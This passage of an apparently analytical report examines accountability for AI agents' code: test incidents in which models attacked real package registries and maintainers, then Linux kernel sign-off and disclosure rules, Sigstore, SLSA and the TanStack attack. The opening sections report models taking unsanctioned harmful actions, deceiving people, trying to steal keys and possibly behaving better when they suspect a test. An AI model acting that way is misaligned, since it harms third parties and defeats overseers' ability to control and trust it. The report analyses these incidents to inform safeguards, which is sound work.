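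The newer Claude models did much better. Mythos 5.1 attempted delivery in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But these models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they would act as their developers intended, so the researchers could not tell whether the models had become safer or only better at noticing tests. In Anthropic's September replica of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The two sets of tests use different scenarios and definitions of harmful action, so an operator could not rely on the rates from either set elsewhere.

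Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has written that everything is simulated. This seems right, because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while it was attacking real people.

### Who noticed, and who told the victims

| | RubyGems | PyPI | myNetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed the harmful code | The registry's team | PyPI's automatic systems | A student bystander |
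| Who identified the operator | Outside researchers | Anthropic, from its own transcripts | AISI, from its own monitoring |
| How long that took | Four months | Unclear; two days once Anthropic began looking | About three days from the first unsanctioned action |
| Who told the victims | The researchers | Anthropic | AISI, with GitHub |
| Who did the clean-up | The registry's team | PyPI removed the package; Anthropic offered the companies help | AISI and GitHub |

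In all three cases, somebody else noticed that the code was harmful before the operator did, or at least without the operator's help. The defenders could remove a package or close a pull request, but they could not find out who was behind it. Only the operator could do that with certainty, and how long it took depended mainly on when the operator looked. An alarm went off during AISI's tests, while Anthropic searched after reading about a competitor's incident. Anthropic's July account gives no date for the PyPI run but places the earliest of the three incidents in April.

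AISI and Anthropic told the victims within about a week of learning of the incidents, which is reasonably fast given that they first had to identify the victims. Both also told the platform involved, since a registry or code host can search for related accounts and packages that a single victim would never see. Neither has named everyone it harmed. This protects the victims from unwanted attention, but outsiders have to trust that each organisation reached every victim. Both arranged for METR to review their incidents independently, which partly answers that concern.

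The practice is voluntary, however, and depends on the operator's willingness to search. The RubyGems team spent hours fighting what it took to be a criminal attack, and according to the researchers, OpenAI had told it nothing by September. A simple standard would be for any organisation running agents with internet access to check its logs whenever a registry reports a large automated attack. In May, that would have meant searching for packages whose names were already public.

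### Real maintainers in an artificial test

Both testers stress that their conditions were unusual. They had switched off safeguards that the public versions have, and they had asked the models to attack something. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked its three main incidents, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. On this view, unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs are weak evidence of what an agent will do when asked to fix a bug.

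That is a fair argument about how often such attacks will happen, but a poor one about who should answer for those that did. AISI and Anthropic chose the conditions, and the people who set up the tests made mistakes in the instructions and in leaving the connection open. The more artificial the conditions were, the more the outcome was due to the organisation that created them. Apart from any question of computer-misuse law, AISI could consent to attacks on its own simulated network, but not on behalf of myNetwork's maintainer. The kernel's maintainers had objected to the University of Minnesota's experiment on similar grounds, although those researchers deliberately deceived reviewers and AISI did not.

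The defence fits the RubyGems incident worst. If OpenAI is right that the tasks were benign, nobody had asked its agents to attack anything. They apparently set out to collect public documents and ended up running code on someone else's server and trying to steal keys. If the tasks were harmless, OpenAI's intentions look better, but the incident is also more relevant to ordinary operators, most of whom give their agents harmless tasks too.

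Realistic tests benefit the public. AISI discovered behaviour it had not anticipated, and a model tested only in an isolated environment might have first shown that behaviour in somebody's product. But this benefit doesn't seem to require putting strangers at risk. AISI's October replays produced the same behaviour without contacting anyone. AISI is now adding finer controls on which sites its agents can reach and monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and it expects to keep much of the realism.

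AISI says it has found no evidence of real-world harm, which is true if harm means infected machines or stolen data. That definition leaves out the time Demir and the maintainer spent dealing with the attack, and the experience of being lied to by what seemed to be two people. AISI's report and Anthropic's July disclosure do not mention compensating anyone for this. Paying for a few hours' work would cost either organisation little, and it would be reasonable to offer, since outsiders did some of the work and the organisations gained the knowledge.

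A heavier penalty could backfire if it fell only on operators that come forward. Most of Anthropic's victims had not noticed anything, and the company could probably have kept quiet without anyone finding out. Outsiders found OpenAI's agents by searching through old packages and recognising a name. The researchers would have had much less evidence if the agents had not happened to put "oai" in so many packages.

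## The Linux kernel's rule: a person signs and the tool is named

Outsiders needed four months to connect the RubyGems flood with OpenAI. The Linux kernel project tries to avoid such searches by having a person answer for each change before maintainers merge it. Its rule on AI agents, which shipped with Linux 7.0 in spring 2026, required a person to sign for every change and take full responsibility for it. It also asked contributors to name the AI tool they had used. A person must still sign, but in October 2026 the kernel's leading maintainers decided to drop the line that recorded the tool.

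### What a sign-off certifies

Every kernel patch carries a line such as "Signed-off-by: Ada Example", followed by an email address. The contributor adds this line to accept the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The kernel project introduced this short text in 2004, a year after the software company SCO sued IBM for allegedly putting SCO's code into Linux. Many other projects have since adopted it.

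A contributor who signs off certifies (a), (b) or (c) below, and in every case (d):

- (a) They created the change, in whole or in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's open-source licence.
- (b) The change builds on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has a suitable open-source licence, and that licence allows them to submit the result.
- (c) Another person who certified (a), (b) or (c) gave them the change directly, and they have not modified it.
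- (d) They understand that the project is public and will keep a record of the contribution indefinitely, including their sign-off.

Clause (c) allows several people to pass a patch along. A maintainer who accepts a patch adds a sign-off below the contributor's, so the commit lists the people who handled it.

The certificate covers the right to submit code, not whether the code works or is safe. Jia Tan could probably have certified clause (a) truthfully for the xz backdoor, because whoever ran that account presumably wrote the code and had the right to license it. The University of Minnesota's honest contributions had sign-offs, but about one in seven was faulty.

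The DCO's clauses fit agent-written code awkwardly, since the person who signs may have written none of it. Red Hat, which sells a Linux distribution and has a commercial interest in AI, argues that this doesn't matter, because nobody has ever read the DCO as requiring every line to be the contributor's own creative work. Developers have always signed for routine code that copyright does not protect. On this reading, a sign-off means that somebody takes responsibility after making a reasonable effort to check.

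That is a sensible reading, but the check is harder for generated code. A developer who copies a function from another project knows where it came from, while one who gets it from an agent usually doesn't know whether the model reproduced somebody's code. Corbet (2025), in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*, doubts that people who submit such code can judge its copyright status any better than the maintainers can. The sign-off therefore gives the project someone to hold responsible for the claim, but it is only weak evidence that the claim is true.

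### The patch that surprised its maintainer

In June 2025 the kernel developer Sasha Levin gave a talk on using large language models (LLMs, the models that agents run on) in kernel work, which Corbet (2025) reported in *Supporting kernel development with large language models*. Levin had used an LLM to generate a kernel patch. Corbet writes that this surprised some developers, including the maintainer who had accepted the patch. Levin said the policy at the time was to accept agents' contributions on the same terms as anyone else's.

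In July, David Alan Gilbert (2025) proposed a "Generated-by" line for any patch that a tool had produced, whether an LLM or an older program such as Coccinelle, which rewrites code by fixed rules. Levin preferred to list the tool as a co-developer without letting it sign off. The developers Vlastimil Babka and Lorenzo Stoakes wanted rules for people to come first, because they feared that publishing instructions for AI tools would look as if the project officially welcomed generated patches.

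The developers also disagreed about whether the tool's name belonged in the permanent record. Jakub Kicinski argued that it mattered only during review and that keeping it afterwards would be free advertising. Kees Cook came to favor keeping the name, because the project might one day need to find every patch a particular tool had produced. Steve Rostedt wanted to look for patterns in a tool's bugs, and Laurent Pinchart thought the record would help with copyright problems. Cook's argument seems the strongest, because a searchable label would help maintainers find every copy of a mistake a model keeps making.

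There was less disagreement about responsibility. Rostedt suggested documenting that a sign-off also means the submitter understands the code and can fix it. Al Viro said every patch needs somebody who can answer questions about it. Levin thought the existing system already provided this, because "AI doesn't send patches on its own - humans do". Six months later, the agents Kai Gritun and MJ Rathbun were opening pull requests on other projects with hardly any human involvement.

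According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the kernel's leading maintainers agreed at their annual summit in December 2025 that a human must be accountable for each patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin promised to write this down but did not commit to enforcing it.

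Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over the kernel, argued in November that any rule should cover tools in general and not treat AI as special. The project adopted general guidelines on tool-generated content and a separate page on AI. Torvalds merged the AI page on 10 February 2026, according to the file's history.

### The terms, and a sample commit

The Linux kernel documentation page *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents from adding sign-offs because only humans can legally certify the DCO. The human who submits a patch must review all the AI-generated code, ensure it complies with the kernel's licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. Nobody can rely on an agent's sign-off to pass along its patch under clause (c) of the DCO.

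The version in Linux 7.0 also asked for an "Assisted-by" line with the name of the AI tool, the model version and any specialised analysis programs. Contributors did not have to list ordinary tools such as editors and compilers. Under that version, the message for an invented patch might have read:

```
net: example: check packet length before reading header

The driver reads the header before it checks the packet's length,
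so a short packet makes it read past the end of the buffer.
Check the length first.

Fixes: 1a2b3c4d5e6f ("net: example: add header parsing")
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
Signed-off-by: Ada Example <ada@example.org>
Signed-off-by: Ben Sample <ben@example.org>
```

The "Fixes" line identifies the earlier commit that introduced the bug. Ada Example submitted the patch and answers for all of it, including the parts Claude wrote. Ben Sample, the maintainer, accepted it. The message doesn't show how closely either of them read the code.

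The Linux kernel's general guidelines, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, apply when a tool created a meaningful part of a contribution, but not when it only corrected spelling, reformatted code or completed a name. Contributors should explain which tools they used, which parts the tools affected and how they tested the result. If most of the code came from a short prompt, they should include the prompt. They must also be able to defend everything they submit. A maintainer may ask for more testing, give the patch lower priority or reject it.

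Part of the AI page is for agents, and Levin wrote it so that coding tools could easily parse it. By September, the kernel documentation included a nine-step procedure for agents that look for bugs. The agent must try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, write and test a fix, and state plainly what it could not test. It must then leave the result to the person using it and "never send anything itself".

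An agent that followed these steps could not act as Kai Gritun did. However, Anthropic's replays showed that a model may fail to follow instructions it received earlier in a run. Any program can also add a sign-off, because it is plain text. If an agent signs with its operator's name, the commit looks the same as if the operator had read the patch and signed it.

### How the Assisted-by line disappeared

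The line had practical problems from the start. In March 2026 Bart Van Assche pointed out that the kernel's own script for checking patches issued a warning about the line when contributors followed the new rule.

On 1 July Christian Brauner, a kernel developer, proposed shortening the line to "Assisted-by: LLM". He argued that naming the model advertised proprietary products and added little or no useful information. Ted Ts'o said that some developers might be using unreleased products whose names were not public. The short form went into the documentation.

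The change also removed Cook's main reason for having a permanent record, because a search for "LLM" finds every labelled patch but can't separate out those from a model with a known fault. The line then served mostly to show reviewers that an AI tool had taken part, which they could learn equally well from an email.

Jeff Layton wanted to abolish the requirement because not everyone followed it and nobody had explained what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman objected that the line was already useful for many patches in the parts of the kernel he maintains. If he suspected that somebody had left it out, he could ask, and "if they lie, well, that's on them". When asked a similar question about enforcement, Babka replied that people could deny using an LLM and nobody could prove otherwise. He thought this had probably happened already with patches to the kernel's memory management.

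Boris Burkov asked how much help should count as assistance, since the same line would cover both a patch generated from a single prompt and one whose author had carefully reviewed the generated code. Another developer suggested adding a comment to the line to describe the tool's role, which could range from translating the commit message to "everything and I have no clue". Brauner answered that each part of the kernel should set its own requirements.

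The maintainers settled the matter at their next summit, in Prague on 8 October, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). Levin, who had written the original page, now proposed removing the line. According to his figures, reported in Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), about 10% of the 18,533 non-merge commits during Linux 7.3 development had the line, although developers were thought to use AI much more widely. Many contributors did not know about the requirement, and others left the line out on purpose. Kroah-Hartman now supported removing it. By early November the Linux kernel documentation no longer included the requirement.

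The 10% figure measures disclosure rather than use, and nobody knows the real share of AI-assisted patches. Devin appears to add its co-author line by default, but the kernel's line depended on contributors knowing about the rule and following it. A reader replying to Corbet on social media had suggested that people would also be less open about using AI if the label made reviewers more hostile.

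LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes LWN's report that maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. The maintainers agreed that this information should go in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. LPAR objects that when serious defects turn up, it will be hard to tell whether an LLM wrote the code. The objection is partly right, because Git does not store the cover letter with the code and a patch sent on its own usually has none. However, investigators can often find cover letters in public email archives.

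The old line was also a poor guide, because so many people omitted it that its absence proved almost nothing. Its presence was more informative, since contributors had little reason to add it falsely. Researchers could have looked for common mistakes in the roughly 1,850 labelled commits in Linux 7.3, though the sample was probably unrepresentative. The project has given up future samples like this in return for simpler commit messages and fewer arguments.

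Pinchart argued in October that clear expectations remain useful even if some contributors ignore them. Torvalds replied that developers should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use, and sarcastically proposed banning compilers as well. His comparison is an argument against banning AI, but not against asking people to disclose it. Being unenforceable isn't enough reason to reject disclosure either, because the sign-off also relies on honesty and nobody proposed dropping that. A better argument is that a false sign-off is easier to expose than a missing AI label. A maintainer can question the person who signed and stop accepting their patches if they can't explain the code, but a contributor asked about a missing label can just deny using AI.

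### Projects that ban generated code

Some other projects ban or restrict AI-generated code. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned it in 2024 because of copyright risk, code quality and ethical concerns, according to It's FOSS. The operating system NetBSD classes LLM-generated code as "tainted" and requires written approval from its core developers before anyone adds it. QEMU, a program that emulates computers, essentially had a ban when David Hildenbrand cited its policy in the kernel debate in August 2025.

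Cook told other kernel developers that a ban would be "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable". Ts'o (2026), in *Quote of the week*, warned that a sloppy definition of AI would cover work going back many years, since kernel developers were using neural networks as early as 2018 to select bug fixes for older versions. Banning all code that involved such tools would mean going back to the kernel in Debian 8. This is a good argument for defining terms carefully, but it hardly applies to Gentoo's ban, which covers generated contributions and not software that helps choose among human ones.

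A ban is as hard to enforce as a disclosure rule, and it gives people who use agents a stronger reason to hide them. PC Gamer's *There is zero point in talking about AI slop* quotes Torvalds making the same point about documentation, that people who send in careless AI patches won't label them. But honest contributors will obey a ban, and a reviewer who recognises an agent can refuse its patch without debating every line, as Shambaugh did at matplotlib. The ban then saves reviewers time, but the project loses some useful patches.

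NetBSD's rule also helps with accountability, because written approval shows that a named person inside the project knew the code was generated and agreed to take it. At Nx, the public accounts do not show whether whoever reviewed the faulty workflow knew that an agent had probably written it.

### The dispute at Node.js

Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, had to decide whether its contributors could sign the DCO for an agent's code. A developer used Claude Code over Christmas 2025 to build a virtual file system for Node.js and said so in the pull request, which had almost 19,000 lines in about 80 files. He describes the dispute in Adventures in Nodeland's *The DCO Debate* (2026).

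Another Node.js collaborator objected and started a petition against AI-assisted development in the core project. He was worried that Claude's training data might include code under incompatible licences and that the model might have reproduced some of it. He had no complaint about the quality of the code. He argued that calling Claude a tool did not resolve the problem, because a copying command is also a tool, and using one to copy somebody else's code does not give the user a right to submit it. The DCO puts the burden of proof on the person who signs.

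The OpenJS Foundation, the legal home of Node.js, sided with the developer on the DCO. Its executive director, Robin Ginn, said the foundation had consulted lawyers and was comfortable with contributors certifying AI-assisted work. The foundation promised to document this position formally. Node.js's technical committee was still due to vote on the wider question when the developer published his account in March.

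A tool can't make copied code legitimate, as the objector says, but his argument would also rule out much human work, because developers often reuse half-remembered code or snippets from websites without knowing the licence. Red Hat recalls that companies worried for years about hidden proprietary code in open-source projects, and that those fears proved unfounded. It accepts that a model sometimes reproduces its training data, and recommends switching on features that flag long matches with existing code. If someone later finds copied code, the sign-off at least identifies whom to ask.

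The foundation's opinion does not specify how carefully a person must read what they sign. The developer says he checked every line of his 19,000-line change, which would take about 48 hours at 400 lines an hour. Each reviewer would need the same time to be as thorough. A developer could take that long over a single large change he designed, and this one accepts responsibility for any bug.

### Signing more than anyone can read

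The kernel's rule sets no limit on how many patches one person may sign. Kit Langton's agents opened an average of 69 pull requests a day on Effect. Someone who spent ten hours a day only reading them would have had less than nine minutes for each. Adding a sign-off to all of them would take seconds, because Git can insert the line automatically.

Overload was already a concern in 2025. Viro called LLMs "a force multiplier" for developers who had for years been submitting machine-generated patches they did not understand, and Kroah-Hartman said the flow of low-quality patches was growing. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that a reviewer of the kernel's memory-management code stopped reviewing it in November 2026 because there were too many poor AI patches and too few people to review them. The reviewer estimated that poor AI patches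 made up about half of the total, if not more.

Hildenbrand had worried about contributors who would feed a reviewer's questions back into the tool that wrote the patch. Such a contributor appears to meet the requirement to answer for the code, but is only relaying the agent's answers and cannot judge them. Corbet doubts that people who submit large amounts of machine-generated code will be able to maintain it, or will care enough to stay and try.

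The rule works better when the person signing knows the code well. In October 2026 Torvalds submitted ten patches to relieve a bottleneck that occurs when many processors read the same file. According to Slashdot, he said Claude Code had written the implementation, the tests and the first documentation under his direction, and he ran the performance tests himself. Reviewers then found a race condition, a bug that appears only when operations happen in a certain order. Torvalds handed the work to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had worked on the same bottleneck before.

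Everyone involved knew who had submitted the patches and what the agent had done, and somebody competent took over the repairs. But Torvalds, who knows the kernel better than almost anyone, still submitted a flaw that others had to find. His patches also attracted expert reviewers at once, and a stranger's patches may not.

The kernel's documentation does not define "full responsibility" any further. In practice it means answering reviewers' questions and fixing mistakes, and maintainers may refuse the next patch from a contributor who fails to do so. It does not include a promise to pay for damage, since the DCO does not mention compensation and the kernel's licence excludes any warranty. If a signed patch destroyed a company's data, the company could use the sign-offs required by the project's rules to identify the people who signed it, but it would have to seek any compensation through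 the law.

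## Signing and attestation, and what they would have shown

A kernel sign-off is plain text, so anyone can type someone else's name into it. A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake, because making one requires a secret key or control of an account. Developers can now sign commits, finished packages, and statements about how they built those packages. Several proposals would extend this to agents' work.

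Such records can show where a package came from and which steps produced it, but not that its code is safe. Attackers showed this in May 2026, when they targeted TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and published malware with genuine records. One TanStack package, @tanstack/history, is the example used here to explain how signing works.

### From a commit to a signed package

Git takes a commit's author, email address, date and message from the developer's computer, so all four can be false. ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* examines a commit that appears in one of GitHub's own repositories under the name and picture of Guillermo Rauch, the chief executive of the web company Vercel. Somebody else made the commit and entered Rauch's email address, which GitHub matched to his account. The commit came from a copy of the repository, and nobody had merged it into the original. It appears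 there because GitHub stores copies together with the original and will display a copy's commits under the original's URL.

Signing makes the name on a commit harder to fake. The developer registers a public key with GitHub and signs each commit with the matching private key, and GitHub then marks the commit "Verified". The signature proves that somebody with access to the private key approved that specific commit, but not that they wrote or read the code. An agent working on the developer's computer may also be able to use the key.

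GitHub's *About commit signature verification* describes gaps in the system. By default, an unsigned commit has no warning label. If a maintainer merges a pull request with the "rebase and merge" option, GitHub rewrites the commits, which removes the contributor's signatures. A commit also keeps its "Verified" badge after the owner revokes the key. If a developer revoked a key in June after learning that someone had stolen it in May, the commits the thief had already signed would still look valid.

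The package needs a signature of its own, because it may not match the repository. Jia Tan signed the xz archives in the traditional way, with a long-lived private key. Maintainers have to keep such keys safe for years, and users have to find out which key to trust. Sigstore, a free service backed by the Linux Foundation's security group, uses accounts instead. According to Sigstore's *Overview*, signing from a build workflow goes like this:

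1. The workflow creates a new pair of keys, one private and one public.
2. It sends the public key to Sigstore along with an identity token, a short-lived credential from GitHub that identifies the workflow and its repository.
3. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity. The certificate is valid for 10 minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*.
4. The workflow signs the package and discards the private key.
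5. Sigstore adds the package's hash, the signature and the certificate to a public log that nobody can edit without being noticed.

Later, a user's software checks that the signature matches the package, that Sigstore issued the certificate, that the identity is the expected one and that the log has an entry for the signature. TanStack can also watch the log for signatures it didn't make.

There is no long-lived key to steal. But Sigstore's *Security model* assumes that a valid identity token is enough proof of ownership, so anyone who gets the workflow's token while it is valid can sign as TanStack.

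### What an attestation contains

A signature alone shows that a certain key or account approved a file. An attestation adds a claim about the file. npm's attestations use a format called in-toto. This shortened example is for version 1.161.9 of @tanstack/history. It combines the standard format with the values TanStack's attestations contained, and short names replace the web addresses:

```
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
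  "subject": [{
    "name": "pkg:npm/%40tanstack/history@1.161.9",
    "digest": { "sha512": "..." }
  }],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "GitHub Actions workflow v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "workflow": {
          "repository": "TanStack/router",
          "ref": "refs/heads/main",
          "path": ".github/workflows/release.yml"
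        }
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [{ "digest": { "gitCommit": "..." } }]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "GitHub-hosted runner" }
    }
  }
}
```

- `_type` gives the version of the in-toto format.
- `subject` identifies the package. The digest is a hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* makes clear that only the digest decides whether an attestation applies to a file. The name is a label.
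- `predicateType` gives the kind of claim that follows, in this case how the package was built. Other kinds can report a security scan or a code review.
- `buildType` tells software how to interpret the build details.
- `externalParameters` identifies the repository, branch and workflow file behind the build.
- `resolvedDependencies` lists what the build took in, including the exact commit.
- `builder` identifies the service that ran the build, which the user has to trust.

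None of these fields records who wrote or reviewed the code, or whether an agent took part.

GitHub introduced these records for npm in April 2023 (*Introducing npm package provenance*, 2023), and the npm contributor bdehamer (2023) proposed the current layout two months later. According to *Details on npm provenance*, npm checks that the name, version and hash in the record match the uploaded package, and that the repository listed in the package matches the one in the certificate. npm then signs a second attestation to confirm that it accepted the package. PyPI publishes similar attestations for Python packages. None of these checks examines what the code does.

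### What the SLSA build levels promise

A record of a build is only as good as the service that made it. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an open framework that grades how far users can rely on such records. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels:

| Build level | What it requires | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the package came about | Mistakes, such as building from a commit that isn't in the repository |
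| 2 | A hosted build service that signs the record itself | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hosted service that also keeps builds from affecting each other and keeps signing secrets away from them | Tampering during the build |

SLSA Level 1 records are trivial to forge. Forging a Level 2 record takes a deliberate attack, though it may be an easy one. According to SLSA, this should deter people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired. That's plausible for employees, but whoever ran the Jia Tan account didn't have a job at xz that they could lose.

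npm's provenance reaches Level 2, according to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), which takes its title from the name of the TanStack malware. Several companies had reported that the malicious packages carried Level 3 attestations. The mistake matters because Level 3 is meant to prevent exactly what the attackers did.

### Malware with genuine provenance

TanStack's founder, Tanner Linsley, published an account of the attack the same day, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces. On 10 May 2026 the attacker copied the TanStack Router repository, gave the copy an unrelated name to keep it out of searches, and added a file of about 30,000 lines. The attacker listed the commit's author as "claude", with an email address made up to look like that of Anthropic's agent. The next morning the attacker opened a pull request called "WIP: simplify history build".

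TanStack had a workflow that measured how much each pull request would add to the size of its packages. It used pull_request_target, the same trigger as the flawed Nx workflow, and ran the contributor's code. The developer who wrote it had seen the danger and tried to give that part read-only access. But that code could still write to the cache, a store of downloaded files that GitHub keeps to speed up later builds. The attacker's code put altered files into the cache under the name TanStack's release workflow would look for. Two minutes later the attacker removed all the changes from the pull request and closed it.

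The altered files stayed there for nearly eight hours, until a maintainer merged someone else's harmless fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the files and ran the attacker's code, which searched the build machine's memory for the identity token and used it to publish directly to npm. In six minutes, two runs of the workflow produced 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. The malware had broken TanStack's tests, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step and reported both runs as failures.

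All 84 versions came with valid attestations, including @tanstack/history 1.161.9, the package in the example above. The repository, branch and workflow in its attestation were all correct, but the attestation didn't show that the workflow had also run a stranger's code.

Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026) calls the TanStack compromise the first documented case of a malicious npm package with valid SLSA provenance. The malware stole passwords and keys, then used them to publish infected versions of other packages its victims maintained. It spread to packages from the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath, and Snyk counted 373 malicious versions across 169 packages. A group known as TeamPCP claimed responsibility, which gives investigators a name to search for but, as with Jia Tan, does not identify a person.

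Snyk recommends configuring npm to accept packages only from a particular workflow and branch. This is sensible, but it would not have stopped the TanStack attack, because the token came from the correct workflow on the main branch. SLSA makes the same point about checking that a package came from the expected builder.

SLSA argues that a Level 3 build service would have prevented the attack, since Level 3 forbids one build from planting files in another's cache and prevents builds from accessing the signing identity. This seems right for this attack. To reach Level 3 on GitHub, though, developers have to run their builds through a shared workflow, which means trusting whoever controls it. Level 3 also guarantees only that the service built the source code faithfully, and the source code may be malicious.

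A simpler measure would have been an alert whenever a failed run published a package. According to SLSA, this would have exposed the attack within minutes. It would not catch an attacker who did not break the tests, and TanStack acknowledged that such an attack could have gone unnoticed for hours longer, as InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) also reports.

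Independent rebuilding would be a stronger check, and Debian's move to reproducible packages makes it easier. The altered cache would not have existed on anyone else's machines, so the malicious packages would not have matched a rebuilt copy. But npm installs packages without comparing them to a rebuilt copy.

At every level, a signed record can be good evidence of where code came from and how it was produced, but it can't establish that the code is safe or what the people behind it wanted. The security company StepSecurity told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, that provenance confirms which pipeline made a package, not whether that pipeline behaved as intended.

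### Whether an agent can be the second reviewer

Build records start from a commit and don't cover how the commit got there. SLSA (2025) added a source track for this in version 1.2, released in November 2025. SLSA's *Source* sets out the track's levels, since it also has them. Level 1 only requires a version control system such as Git. Level 2 requires the code host to keep a history that nobody can rewrite and to issue records of who made each change and when. Level 3 requires the host to enforce the project's rules and record that it did so. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch.

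The specification requires either that one trusted person submits a change and another reviews it, or that two trusted persons review it. It defines a trusted person as a human whom the project has authorised to propose and approve changes, so an agent cannot be one. A change that an agent submits through its own account therefore needs two human reviewers, as does a change from a stranger.

But if a trusted developer submits the agent's work under their own name, one other reviewer is enough. The rule gives developers a small reason to hide the agent's involvement. It also counts the developer as one of the two people even if they never read the code.

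The specification allows a project to let a "trusted robot", automation it has authorised for defined tasks, merge changes without two reviewers. Its examples are Dependabot, which updates dependencies, and bots that move code between repositories. No one person must be able to influence the robot's identity or codebase alone. That should exclude an agent like MJ Rathbun, whose operator could rewrite its instructions at any time. An agent run by a company under shared control might formally qualify, although a stranger could still try to steer it through the text of a pull request. If a project granted an agent this exception, the project's Level 4 code could include changes that no person had reviewed, and users would have to check which exceptions the project had made.

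In April 2025, seven months before the release, SLSA (2025) described two-person review as a controversial topic in its own community. One obvious difficulty is that a library with a single maintainer can never reach Level 4.

Source records would have helped with an attack on Red Hat three weeks after the one on TanStack. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that on 1 June 2026 an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to add malicious commits outside the normal history of several repositories, and no reviewer saw them. The build workflows then published at least 32 malicious packages with valid provenance.

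Under the source track, a code host may be unable to vouch for a commit that never reached a protected branch. Users who required a source record could have refused those packages. They would still have accepted TanStack's malicious versions, because nobody had tampered with the source code on its main branch.

### Records of an agent's work

Nothing described so far would tell a user that an agent wrote part of a package. There are three main ideas for adding this.

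The most detailed kind of record attributes code line by line. *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft standard from Cursor, the code editor company, defines a file that records whether each range of lines came from a human, an AI, a mixture of the two, or an unknown author. The file might, for example, attribute lines 42 to 67 of a program to a particular Claude model and link to the conversation that produced them. To trace a faulty line, a maintainer uses Git to find the commit that last changed it, then looks up the record for that commit. This could have shown whether Claude Code wrote the unsafe lines in the Nx workflow. The note on the pull request could only suggest that it did.

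The developer's own tools create the record, and the draft has no field for a signature. A developer can edit the record, delete it or never turn on recording. The draft has no standard field for the operator's name, and a record can be valid without naming the model. The link to the conversation might lead to the operator, but only if the company that stores the conversation keeps it and agrees to share it. The draft also doesn't specify what should happen when somebody rewrites the project's history, which can separate a record from its commit.

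Adoption is at an early stage. In April 2026 the consultancy Thoughtworks put the standard in the "Assess" category of its technology guide and noted early interest from some teams, without saying how many (*Agent Trace*, 2026). One program that implements the standard, *agent-trace CLI*, keeps its records on the developer's computer and writes nothing into the repository unless the developer chooses to share them. Another tool, *agentdiff 0.1.30*, does sign its records, which include the agent, the model, part of the prompt and the lines affected. The signature makes later changes to a record detectable, but if the developer controls the tool, the signature can't show that the record was complete when it was signed.

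A second idea is to attest to the agent's whole session. The in-toto format allows any kind of claim, so someone could sign a statement that a commit came from a particular model, operator and session. Balić (2025), in *Outcome Liability*, calls for signed records of every step an agent takes and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models, prompts, plans and reviewers behind a piece of software. The program that runs the agent could also include the hash of the previous step in each record, so removing a step from the middle would leave a mismatch.

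An attestation's reliability depends on who signs it. An operator can name the wrong model or leave out an embarrassing session. An AI company could reliably confirm that its model produced certain text, but may not know what the operator did with that text. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between providers so that none of them would have the full record. A code host could confirm the account and the time, but would have to rely on the operator to identify the model. A reliable attestation would probably need signatures from more than one of these parties, which remains largely a proposal.

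Separate accounts for agents are the simplest option and already the most common. GitHub lets an agent act through a bot account and marks the bot's commits as verified if the request came from the bot and didn't supply a different author. Copilot and Devin have such accounts. The verified mark protects against a forgery like the one at TanStack, where the attacker could type "claude" as the author's name but could not have obtained a verified signature from Anthropic's app.

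The forgery also shows that people may have reasons to label their own work as an agent's. The TanStack malware hid stolen data in commits under the same false name, with the message "chore: update dependencies", presumably because maintainers are used to routine commits from bots.

A bot account usually identifies the product rather than the operator, and a product like Copilot has thousands of users. Several other agents still work through the developer's own account, and operators don't have to set up a separate one.

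### Four cases, tested against each record

The table assumes each kind of record had been in use at the time. "Tracing" means the record would have helped investigators afterwards but would not have stopped anything.

| Record | xz | Nx | Kai Gritun | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed commits | Jia Tan's key on each commit. Tracing, but only to a false name. | The key or account behind the flawed workflow. Tracing only. | The account's key, but not the agent or operator. Little help. | Nothing, since a package doesn't need a commit. |
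| Sigstore signature on the package | Jia Tan's account. Tracing, again to a false name. | No signature from Nx's workflow on the malicious versions. Prevention only if installers had required one. | The projects that released the code. No help. | Whichever accounts the agents used. Tracing at best. |
| Build provenance | None for an archive made by hand. Possible prevention if distributions had required it. | None for the malicious versions, as happened. Tracing; prevention if npm had required it. | A correct record of each project's build. No help. | A repository and workflow, if the agents had used any. Tracing at best. |
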